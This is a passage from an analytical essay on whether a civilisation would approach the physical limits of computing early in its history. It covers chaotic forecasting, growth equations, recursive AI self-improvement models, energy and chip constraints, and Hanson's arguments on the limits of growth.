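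Much faster computers could run those equations. Halving the spacing of a weather model's grid in all three dimensions, along with its time step, takes 16 times as much computing. Leaving memory aside, the ultimate laptop's advantage of 5 × 10^32 could shrink the grid spacing from 9 kilometres to 0.06 millimetres, finer than the smallest eddies. But nobody could measure the starting conditions at that resolution or track the molecular motion that would also affect the forecast.

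Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, produced weather forecasts with some skill at 33 days, beyond the usual limit of about two weeks, but they did so by working backwards from weather that had already happened. They used that weather to adjust the starting conditions of the AI model GraphCast for 732 forecasts in 2020. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the skill at 33 days came from a subset that they tuned over a longer period. When they gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, so much of the adjustment had compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

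AI models are also a poor guide to how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to training data that omit fast, small-scale motion. The AI model Pangu-Weather gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days when it advances in 24-hour steps. A version trained on one-hour steps shows more realistic error growth but is useful for only 2 days. The two-week limit therefore still looks roughly right for forecasts made in advance.

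### Control and statistics

A civilisation that cannot forecast a system may still be able to control it. Suppose errors grow fivefold every second, and a controller measures the system to within a millimetre and corrects it each second. The error then stays within about 5 millimetres indefinitely, without any long-range forecast. The forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which moves chaotically when left alone but can stay upright if vibrated rapidly. Heninger notes that skilled pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps where its path is predictable.

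Sensitivity to small changes can even make a system easier to control, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) describes work by Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun, who used sets of forecasts to find small interventions that would steer a simulated chaotic system. For real weather, *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) proposes the modest goal of stopping errors from growing in one region for a limited time. Control on this scale remains theoretical, and it would need equipment and energy as well as computing.

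The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. Nobody can accurately forecast the temperature in Paris on a given day next year, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* accepts this while arguing that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. The argument is persuasive for detailed forecasts but weaker for achievement in general, because people already accomplish a great deal in a world full of chaotic systems, and nobody has shown that people have found most of the regularities in it.

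### Questions that need experiments

A computer cannot extract information about the world that its data don't contain. If two theories agree with every observation so far, no calculation on those observations can decide between them. Even simple questions can need a lot of data. It takes roughly 10,000 tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. If the bias is ten times smaller, it takes a hundred times as many, however fast the computer that analyses them.

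Ord lists several limits that would apply even to an optimal reasoner, including the need for experiments. He adds that existing training data lack much of what people know but never put into words, so a very capable system might still be unable to learn certain skills.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks of identical design on different selections of data from a small artificial weather system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables never reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but those trained on all the variables at short intervals came close. Because the networks with complete data also reproduced the fast error growth, their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The right data therefore depend on the task, and a better network design could not make up for missing data.

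Computing can replace experiments where people already know the underlying laws well enough. Chess and pure mathematics need no experiments, and a simulation based on quantum mechanics can predict the behavior of many molecules. But people had to establish those laws by measurement. A faster computer can also help people choose which drug to test, for example. But to learn the drug's effect over 20 years, they may still have to wait for the result unless they find a reliable early sign of it.

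### When a small gain matters

Diminishing returns on one measure can hide large gains on another. If an agent completes each step of a long task with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task, Sinha and colleagues calculate that it has an even chance of finishing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. This is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 per cent, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets the agent finish a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

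One test of this used a task that required almost no knowledge. The model received a list of words with a number for each, and had to keep a running total as words came up. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones kept the total right for many more steps. Accuracy also fell as the task went on, so the formula is too simple. Part of the drop came from models making more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned step by step before answering didn't have this problem. The best of them in September 2025, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for the runner-up.

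Forecasting even a few days further ahead can also have large practical benefits. According to Zhang and colleagues, the five-day forecast of an Atlantic hurricane's path in 2016 was more accurate than the two-day forecast in 1990, which may have saved billions of dollars. The three extra days, though a modest gain for decades of growth in computing, can be enough time to evacuate a city.

Premise 3 holds up well, since blind search and chaotic systems both set limits that better software cannot remove. The need for experiments lowers the effective ceiling further, which also supports the first conclusion. But better methods can achieve much more with the same computing, so we can infer little about the ceiling on achievement from a limit in operations per second.

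The evidence for Premise 5 is mixed. A machine that goes from a tenth of its physical limit to the full limit can do ten times as much computing. With that increase, a blind search can cover 3.3 more yes-or-no choices, which is hardly noticeable. A problem that takes n³ steps can be about twice as large, and a civilisation that wants to run more minds can run ten times as many. The premise is therefore plausible for search and long-range forecasting, but false for goals whose value grows in proportion to computing.

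## How fast a civilisation could approach the limits

Premise 4 is that a civilisation gets close to the limits early in its history. Steady growth in computing would achieve that within a few centuries or millennia, even without an intelligence explosion. The premise fails if growth fades long before computing gets close to the limits. Past research suggests that growth fades unless people keep putting more resources into it.

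### Steady growth for a few centuries

Lloyd put the gap between the computers of 2000 and the ultimate laptop at forty orders of magnitude. Closing it would take about 133 doublings, or 266 years at one doubling every two years (he gave a round figure of 250). He doubted that the trend would last, because Moore's law is "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". He also wrote that two more decades at this pace would produce computers that process information at the scale of individual atoms. Twenty-five years later, commercial chips still use far more than one atom per bit.

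Whether the pace lasts matters more than its exact value. The first column of results below covers Lloyd's whole gap. The second stops at 10^40 operations per second, his estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter.

| Annual growth | Years to gain 40 orders of magnitude | Years to gain 30 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 57 | 43 |
| 3.3-fold | 77 | 58 |
| 41 per cent (doubling every two years) | 266 | 199 |
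| 10 per cent | 970 | 720 |
| 1 per cent | 9,300 | 6,900 |
| 0.1 per cent | 92,000 | 69,000 |

All of these periods are short compared with a million years. For the forty orders of magnitude to last that long, growth would have to average less than 0.01 per cent a year, or one doubling every 7,500 years. Premise 4 therefore requires growth to continue, but it doesn't have to be fast.

Human history gives mixed evidence about how fast a civilisation could approach the limits. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that population and the economy have grown faster and faster over the last million years, with a growth rate roughly proportional to the population, but growth was extremely slow for most of that time. Rapid growth in computing is less than a century old, so it is weak evidence about the next thousand years.

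*Universal Limits on Computation* puts a firm upper limit of 600 years on Moore's law, based on 1.35 × 10^120 bits as the most a civilisation could ever process. Lloyd's upper estimate of 2 × 10^31 operations for all human computing up to about 2002 gives nearly the same answer. If computing speed doubles every two years, the running total does too, and would reach 10^120 after 295 doublings, or 590 years. Gordon Moore's original 1965 forecast was a doubling every year, which would reach the same total in 295 years.

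A larger total would barely change this. If reversible computing allowed a billion times as many operations, growth at the rate of Moore's law would use them up in another 60 years. That growth must end much sooner in any case, because the limit assumes that a civilisation collects matter from billions of light years away, and in 600 years its probes could travel at most 600 light years.

### Better machines and more machines

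A civilisation can increase its computing by improving its machines or by building more of them. Only improving them brings it closer to Lloyd's limit on computation per kilogram, while building more brings it closer to the limits on its matter and energy.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects recent estimates of growth in AI computing, many of them from the research organisation Epoch AI. The computing power that developers use to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although data since 2024 are scarce. The total stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months.

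Those figures combine better chips with more chips, but we can roughly separate the two. If chips improve at Lloyd's pace, by a factor of 1.4 a year, their number must grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year to account for the rest of the growth. Davidson and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. If each chip keeps drawing the same power and their number grows at that rate, they would within seven or eight years need as much electricity as the whole world uses today. Buying more chips can therefore sustain this pace for only a few more years, unless electricity supply grows just as fast.

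Software is improving too. Estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given result falls range from about threefold a year for the first stage of training to tenfold a year for the whole process. Over a longer period, the computing needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Better software lets a machine achieve more, but it doesn't bring the machine closer to its maximum number of operations per second.

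### Computers that speed up their own design

The growth table assumes a constant rate. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how growth might speed up if AI did all the research behind Moore's law. When computers become twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next take one year, six months, three months and so on. These times add up to four years, so in this model computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

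The model becomes unbelievable long before then. The eleventh doubling would have to take about 17 hours, including the design and manufacture of the new chips. At that point, computers would be only about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and 37 of Lloyd's forty orders of magnitude would remain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time even if speed doesn't double with each one. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the nth works n² times as fast as the first. The generations then take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation works only n times as fast, they take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and the total grows without limit. Ord describes both models but objects that Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital, and that there are practical limits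 to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

### How strong the feedback must be

Economists often describe such feedback with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is some measure of capability and k is a constant. The exponent r shows how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement, because doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, it is slower than exponential, and with r = 1/2, for example, A eventually grows with the square of time. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at the time

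t = 1 / (k(r − 1)A₀^(r−1)),

where A₀ is the starting level.

We can apply this equation to Lloyd's gap by letting A be a computer's speed. In each row below, growth starts at his rate of one doubling every two years, and only r differs.

| r | Time to gain 40 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 × 10^20 years |
| 0.8 | 1.4 billion years |
| 0.9 | 290,000 years |
| 0.95 | 5,700 years |
| 0.99 | 440 years |
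| 1 | 266 years |
| 1.1 | 29 years |

The possibility that r is below 1 seems to me the most serious threat to Premise 4. A value slightly below 1 could go unnoticed for decades, yet at r = 0.9 the gap lasts more than a thousand times as long as at r = 1. At r = 0.8, a civilisation a million years old would still be far from the ultimate laptop.

With a fixed number of researchers, r is probably below 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research, because ideas get harder to find. Past growth in computing therefore depended heavily on growing numbers of researchers and growing budgets. But a civilisation's resources are finite (Premise 2), so growth that depends on adding more of them must eventually slow down.

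Machines that do research could remove this dependence. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, progress is proportional to L^λ A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and its labour is proportional to A, progress is proportional to A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is then exponential or faster if λ is at least as large as β, because the extra labour makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

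### Why the time per generation matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. People or machines have to design, build and test each new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that capability can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes at least a day, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each one adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however strong the feedback is.

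The next table shows how much difference this makes. All three columns start at 1 and grow by about 10 per cent in the first year. The middle column follows the equation with r = 2 and k = 0.1. The last column uses the same feedback, but improvement happens once a year.

| Year | Steady 10 per cent growth | Continuous feedback | Feedback in yearly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 10 | 4.3 |
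| 10 | 2.6 | infinite | 6.1 |
| 15 | 4.2 | – | 16,000 |
| 19 | 6.1 | – | 2 × 10^52 |

The stepwise version never reaches infinity, but it gains more than forty orders of magnitude in 19 years. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite capability but still allows an extremely fast approach to the limits.

Even a rising growth rate doesn't imply that a measure will reach infinity in a finite time. Ord imagines a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would gain forty orders of magnitude in 68 months, but it would still be finite at every date.

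For continuous growth, Ord replaces kA^r with a general function f(A). The time capability takes to climb from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upwards. If that integral is finite, capability reaches infinity in finite time. For f(A) = A log A, growth is faster than exponential, but the integral is infinite, so capability does not reach infinity in finite time. Ord says this might happen if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn from each other, so that each one's contribution rises with log A and their combined progress is proportional to A log A.

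The condition depends on f over its whole range. Measuring how progress responds to capability today can't settle whether an explosion will follow, because returns may weaken or strengthen later.

Generation times vary widely. Redesigning the software that surrounds a language model may take seconds, and improving its training may take months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, might take decades. The short cycles improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

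Slow hardware cycles matter most for Lloyd's limit. If every new way of making computers took 20 years to develop and raised performance a hundredfold, reaching the limit would take 20 such technologies and 400 years. That is slower than Moore's law, but still early in the history of a long-lived civilisation.

Ord considers it plausible that growth will start at the exponential pace of human research, then become faster than exponential as AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, at a higher rate, until it levelled off near some ceiling. Even if AI only sped everything up tenfold, without changing the shape of the curve, Lloyd's 266 years would shrink to 27.

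### How far each kind of progress could go

Davidson and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Forethought, estimated separately how far software, chip technology and chip production could raise effective compute.

For software, they start with the roughly 10^24 floating-point operations that a human brain performs as a person grows up and learns. Writing before the release of GPT-6, they assumed that training it would take about 10^29. If a machine's operations are as useful as a brain's, matching the brain's efficiency would cut training compute by five orders of magnitude. A learner could also do better than a brain, for example by studying full time with better material, and they estimate this further gain at 4 to 12 orders. The total is 9 to 17 orders, with a midpoint of 13. The starting assumptions are rough, so the midpoint could easily be wrong by several orders.

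Epoch AI estimates that current methods of making chips leave room for a roughly 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency. The limit for computers that erase information is higher. Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If each operation on 8-bit numbers takes about ten erasures, that would allow 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today, a gain by a factor of about 3 million. Reversible computing could go further.

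Chip production depends on energy. In one estimate, AI could increase its share of the world's electricity a hundredfold, to 10–30 per cent, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these changes would increase the energy available to AI by about five orders of magnitude. Solar collectors in space could add nine more by capturing the Sun's entire output. The total of 14 orders is probably too low, because each step is rounded down. AI now uses at most about 10^10 watts of electricity, which is more than 16 orders of magnitude below the Sun's output.

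The table shows how long each source of growth would last at recent rates. The rates for chips come from the rough split above.

| Source of growth | Estimated room in orders of magnitude | Growth per year | Years until it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 3- to 10-fold | 13 to 27 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 1.4-fold | 40 |
| Chip production | 14 | 2.3-fold | 39 |

On the table's estimates, present growth rates can't last even half a century, although the room for improvement looks enormous. None of these figures is a forecast. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and have limited confidence in its conclusions.

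They also estimate how far an intelligence explosion could go, depending on what AI can improve. If AI could improve only software, effective compute could rise by about 13 orders of magnitude. If it could also improve chip technology, the rise could reach 19 orders. Adding chip production brings the total to 24 with energy collected on Earth, or 33 with the Sun's whole output. An explosion in software alone could therefore happen quickly and then stop, with most of the possible hardware gains still to be made.

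### Factories, energy and experiments

Achieving the full 33 orders of magnitude would require industry on a vast scale. Raising the energy supply 3,000-fold with solar power on Earth would mean capturing about half the sunlight the planet absorbs. The Sun's total output is more than 13 orders of magnitude above humanity's present 2 × 10^13 watts, so reaching it would mean repeating the growth of the whole history of industry many times over.

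Energy use growing at 3 per cent a year, an ordinary rate of economic growth, would cover that gap in about 1,000 years. Self-replicating machines might do it much faster, but a civilisation that never built them could still approach this limit early if it could sustain 3 per cent growth for a millennium. The need to build factories and power plants therefore rules out the most explosive scenarios more clearly than Premise 4.

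*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) reaches a similar result for a single computing facility. It converts the facility's power supply, cooling and data bandwidth into upper limits on how quickly an AI system can improve, and shows when these limits alone prevent capability from becoming infinite. If a fixed power supply holds improvement to a constant amount per year, for example, a civilisation would not gain forty orders of magnitude in any realistic time.

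Experiments may slow AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a tenth of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and most of the rest went into experiments. Faster-thinking researchers would help less if they had to wait for computing time. One study of how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing was inconclusive.

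Progress can also stall when AI is good at improving only part of a process. Suppose training a model involves two tasks that each take half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computation for that task, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven abilities to cause growth spurts that fade once the unimproved part limits progress. AI might also get better at writing and testing algorithms without improving as much at other valuable work. Technological intelligence in the broad sense would then lag behind.

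### The strength of the feedback loop today

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI already contributes enough to AI research to speed up progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside resources. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale.

Their central estimate is that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. To keep this pace, research effort must triple every time efficiency does. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so the loop can sustain itself only if seven points make research about three times as productive, a gain of roughly 15 per cent per point. Based on engineers' reports, they estimate a gain of about 9 per cent per point, which makes research less than twice as productive over seven points. With gains that small, progress from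 the loop alone would slow down.

The result is sensitive to uncertain inputs. One estimate on their list has software improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent per point, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

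Engineers' estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable, but they have been rising. In one survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview reports a roughly fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is strengthening. In a note on the work, METR (2026) calls the calculation "very loose" and finds no possible bottleneck certain enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

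Fast progress does not by itself show that feedback is strong. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether an outbreak will grow. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. A system can pass this point before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid below it, for example because companies are buying more chips.

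### Which limits come early

A civilisation could plausibly approach the limits for ordinary, heat-producing computers around one star early in its history. By the estimates above, it has about six and a half orders of magnitude to gain in energy efficiency and 13 in energy supply. At a combined growth rate of 1 per cent a year, this would take about 4,600 years. Growth would have to fall far below the rates of recent centuries, and stay there, to delay this for hundreds of thousands of years. That could happen if research becomes much harder, or if people decide to stop growing.

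Improving ordinary chips won't lead to the ultimate laptop, which would compute with a billion-degree plasma. Lloyd's 250-year estimate assumes that a new method always arrives in time, including for the last ten or so orders of magnitude, which require conditions that atoms can't survive.

A civilisation can't reach the limit on its total resources early, because its probes can't travel faster than light. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, so settling all of it would provide about 11 orders of magnitude more energy than a single star. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, and even if settling it took only 100,000 years, the energy supply would grow by an average of less than 0.03 per cent a year. Beyond the galaxy, the matter within reach increases at most with the cube of the distance travelled. Half of the matter a civilisation ever reaches therefore lies in the outermost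 fifth of that distance, which its probes reach only after billions of years.

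## Whether progress near the limits would be incremental

A civilisation that made every improvement possible around its own star within a few thousand years could still have millions of years ahead of it. According to Premise 5, gains near the limits are small, so little would improve in that time. Whether this is true depends on what stops growth and on what the civilisation wants more of.

### Technological maturity and the completion conjecture

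Bostrom defines technological maturity as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. The definition leaves open whether any civilisation will reach that level.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He uses "technology" for any useful information that people can pass on, including language, sorting algorithms and double-entry bookkeeping. Under this conjecture, the order of discovery matters little in the long run, because better instruments and theories may later make a line of research that nobody funds now so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

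Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with physics but so difficult that even an endless effort would never produce it. For instance, people could not find a design that required a blind search through 2^500 possibilities, since all the matter in the visible universe could have tried only about 2^399 so far. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere.

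The conjecture is about which kinds of things a civilisation can do, whereas a limit on computing restricts how much it can do. A civilisation that knew how to build every possible machine would still have only the energy of the stars it had reached. Another might run its computers at Lloyd's limit and still not know how to cure some disease, so reaching that limit would not by itself make a civilisation technologically mature.

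### How growth slows below a ceiling

The standard model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

where A is capability, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when the ceiling is far away. The term in brackets is the share of the room that remains. When A is tiny, it is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As A approaches K, it falls towards zero and so does growth.

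The table uses Lloyd's rate of one doubling every two years for the early, unrestricted growth.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the early rate | Years to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 7 |
| 10% | 90% | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 6 |
| 90% | 10% | 7 |
| 99% | 1% | 7 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | – |

A computer that starts forty orders of magnitude below the ceiling takes about 266 years to reach half the ceiling speed and another 20 to reach 99.9 per cent of it. Its speed increases most per year at the halfway point, so someone living then would have little warning that growth was about to level off. Once the computer reaches 99.9 per cent, even a million years of work could add only the remaining 0.1 per cent.

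The logistic curve is only one possible shape. Ord allows for any braking effect that starts out negligible and eventually cancels growth. The effect could come from having less room to improve as a system nears perfection. It could also come from the difficulty of managing a system as it grows larger and more complex, which might stop progress well before anything is optimal.

Suppose the last improvements are especially hard to find, and growth depends on the square of the remaining room, (1 − A/K)². Going from 90 to 99 per cent of the ceiling then takes about 270 years instead of 7, and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes 2,600. Each further tenfold reduction in the remaining gap takes about ten times as long as the last. This version matches the second conclusion more closely, because a civilisation could always improve further but would take longer and longer to do so.

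Diminishing returns don't produce a ceiling without some additional limit, though. Ord points out that in the usual economic models, research gets harder in the same proportion at every level, so progress slows but never stops.

### When only expansion is left

Once a civilisation can no longer improve its machines, it can still build more of them with matter from further away. If its probes travel outwards at a constant speed, the distance they have covered is proportional to the time t since they left, and the volume they have reached is proportional to t³. In a region with evenly spread matter, resources R therefore grow as t³. Their growth rate is

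(dR/dt)/R = 3t²/t³ = 3/t.

To double its resources, the civilisation must increase its radius by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26, which takes 26 per cent as long as it has already spent expanding. This percentage doesn't depend on the speed of the probes.

| Years since expansion began | Growth per year | Years until resources double |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 |
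| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 260,000 |

The cubic rule overestimates growth because stars are not evenly spread. Our galaxy is a thin disc, so beyond about a thousand light years the matter within reach grows more like t². Growth nearly stops when the probes reach the edge of the galaxy, and resumes when they reach another one. Eventually, the expansion of the universe ends it altogether.

Growth would be slower still if a civilisation used up energy as it went. A reader of *Limits To Growth*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, pictured an economy that exists only on the surface of an expanding sphere, because everything inside has turned into useless heat. The sphere's surface area grows as t², so the growth rate is 2/t, and after 1,000 years the next doubling takes about 410 years instead of 260.

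The yearly additions keep getting larger, even though these growth rates look incremental. The space within 1,000 light years of the Sun contains roughly ten million stars. At that size, growth of 0.3 per cent a year would add about 30,000 stars annually, each with as much energy as the civilisation once had in total.

Under the cubic rule, resources grow by a factor of a billion between the thousandth year and the millionth. That is nine orders of magnitude, compared with forty in Lloyd's original gap, so a civilisation that values each tenfold increase equally would make most of its progress early. But a civilisation that wants to support as many minds as possible would gain all but a billionth of its millionth-year resources after the thousandth year. Whether Premise 5 is true therefore depends on which goal the civilisation has, even if its resources grow in the same way.

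### Hanson's calculation

In 2009 Hanson argued that economic growth cannot continue at familiar rates for even ten thousand years, because by then people would have learned everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms, and they could not gather new atoms faster than light allows. If the world economy keeps doubling about every 15 years, it will grow by a factor of about 10^200 in ten thousand years. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms. Since the economy supports about ten billion people today, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at the present standard of living. Slower growth only postpones the problem, since one doubling per century for a million years gives a factor of 10^3010.

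The economist Bryan Caplan replied that economics is about value and not matter. He argued that once virtual reality is good enough, everyone could rule a simulated utopia, and nobody would care whether it was accurate at the molecular level, so a shortage of atoms need not stop people from having whatever they want.

Hanson answered with a hypothetical gamble for someone at subsistence level whose satisfaction grows with the square root of income. For this person, a standard of living 10^140 times higher would be 10^70 times as satisfying. They should therefore turn down today's average income, about twenty times subsistence, for a gamble that delivers the higher standard only if 69 ten-sided dice all land on 1. Hanson doubted that any experience could be worth such odds to a human being.

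Caplan replied with the example of a universe containing one person and a machine that turns whatever he thinks into reality, and asked why we shouldn't call that person's standard of living infinite. Hanson asked whether this person, starting from an ordinary life, would give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine. If not, the machine is worth only a finite amount to him. This seems a good answer for people with roughly human preferences. Hanson conceded that someone might design creatures who could value an experience highly enough to accept that trade.

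*Staving off cosmic Malthus*, a 2009 reply on another blog, objects that Hanson counts atoms to estimate how densely information or minds could fill space, when there may be more "room at the bottom". There may well be, since the ultimate laptop holds about two million bits for every atom in the original kilogram of matter. But even the 1.35 × 10^120 bits that Krauss and Starkman allow for the whole future are negligible beside 10^3010. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* combines Hanson's figures with limits on computing and energy, and likewise expects growth rates to fall to near zero.

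Growth at a rate near zero can still produce large gains over a long time. At 0.001 per cent a year, nobody would notice any change in a lifetime, yet after a million years the economy would be 22,000 times as large. Hanson's calculation rules out long periods of growth at familiar rates, but not large total gains, so it supports Premise 5 only if "incremental" refers to change over a year or a century.

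### Stalls and later jumps

The smooth curves above are based on a single ceiling. Ord lists six ceilings at which an intelligence explosion might level off, most of them lower than any limit imposed by physics. The last column gives the most obvious way past each one.

| Ceiling | Ord's reason | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner needs experiments and can lose an unfair game | Nothing |
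| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has one star | Expansion, slowly |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limit | A new way of computing |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may waste most of its computing | A new kind of program |
| Training data | Much knowledge is unrecorded or hard to put into words | New measurements and experience |
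| Earlier stalls | The first system may have built-in weaknesses | A different starting point |

A civilisation that reaches the third ceiling could still make a large advance after its progress seemed to have levelled off. Its chips would improve by less each decade, its researchers would find only small refinements, and a logistic curve would fit its records well. Then someone might work out how to build a practical reversible computer. A ten-centimetre cube that erases a bit at every step and cools itself by radiation can perform about 10^22 operations per second, while its atoms could in principle perform 10^40. Closing even a small part of that gap would improve performance more than all the refinements of the previous thousand years.

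Human history contains long plateaus of this kind. Hutter cites estimates by Hanson that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Someone measuring growth at the end of the Stone Age would have found almost none over tens of thousands of years, and might have inferred a ceiling many orders of magnitude too low. Bostrom notes that nobody at the time could have detected such a slow trend, because they lacked the records and dating methods to compare distant periods.

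Suppose a civilisation makes ten breakthroughs, each of which raises its computing power a thousandfold over a century and is followed by 10,000 years of minor improvements. Its computing power would grow by thirty orders of magnitude in about 100,000 years. The second conclusion would be literally true of this civilisation, since 99 per cent of those years bring only minor improvements, but it would be misleading because nearly all of the progress comes in the remaining one per cent.

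A civilisation could partly protect itself against mistaking a stall for the end of progress. Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses simulations and known physical laws to study machines that nobody can build yet. Lloyd's calculation is an example, and a civilisation with ordinary chips could use it to work out how far it was from the physical limit. There is no comparable calculation for algorithms, so a civilisation could know how much its hardware could still improve without knowing the same about its software.

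If the completion conjecture is true and research never ceases, people will eventually overcome every stall that a possible technology could end. That makes a final plateau more likely but gives no reason to expect smooth progress toward it. I see no good way to estimate how long the stalls would last.

### More designs than anyone can try

The number of possible inventions can be enormous even when the amount of computing is fixed. If a machine can include or leave out each of 300 parts, it has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible versions, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A civilisation with no new resources could keep trying new designs for as long as its energy lasted, and some might be far better than anything it already had.

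The number of designs matters less than the ability to pick out the good ones. Hutter describes a library that contains every possible book. It includes a correct account of everything but provides no information, because readers cannot tell that account from the false ones.

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built this distinction into a theory of growth. He models new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the new varieties an agricultural research station creates by cross-pollinating existing plants. He concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is the ability to turn many potential ideas into usable ones.

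A simplified example shows why. Researchers start with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs, and one pair in a hundred gives a useful new idea. If they can test every new pair each year, the number of ideas grows faster than exponentially, from 100 to 150, 212, 324, 624 and then about 2,000 after five years. If they can test only 5,000 pairs a year, they add 50 ideas every year, however many pairs remain untested. The total then grows by 50 per cent in the first year but by only about 0.1 per cent in the thousandth.

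Today researchers can get around this limit by adding more people and computers, but at a physical ceiling they no longer could. New ideas would then arrive at a constant rate at best, so each year's ideas would be a shrinking fraction of the total. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on models of this kind, accepts that people can say very little about the long-run course of technology, since innovation means creating things nobody knows about yet. It argues that these models still give some insight into how progress may look over very long periods.

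The value of additional ideas depends on how good the rare best ones are. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a general theorem that relates the best of N random draws to N and to how quickly the chance of an exceptional result falls off. Suppose a civilisation tests 10^20 new designs every year. In the "thin tail" column, the chance that a design's quality exceeds x is e^(−x), so the best of N designs has a quality of about ln N. In the "heavy tail" column, the chance is 1/x², so the best has a quality of about √N.

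| Years of testing | Designs tested | Best design, thin tail | Best design, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 46 | 10^10 |
| 1,000 | 10^23 | 53 | 3 × 10^11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^26 | 60 | 10^13 |

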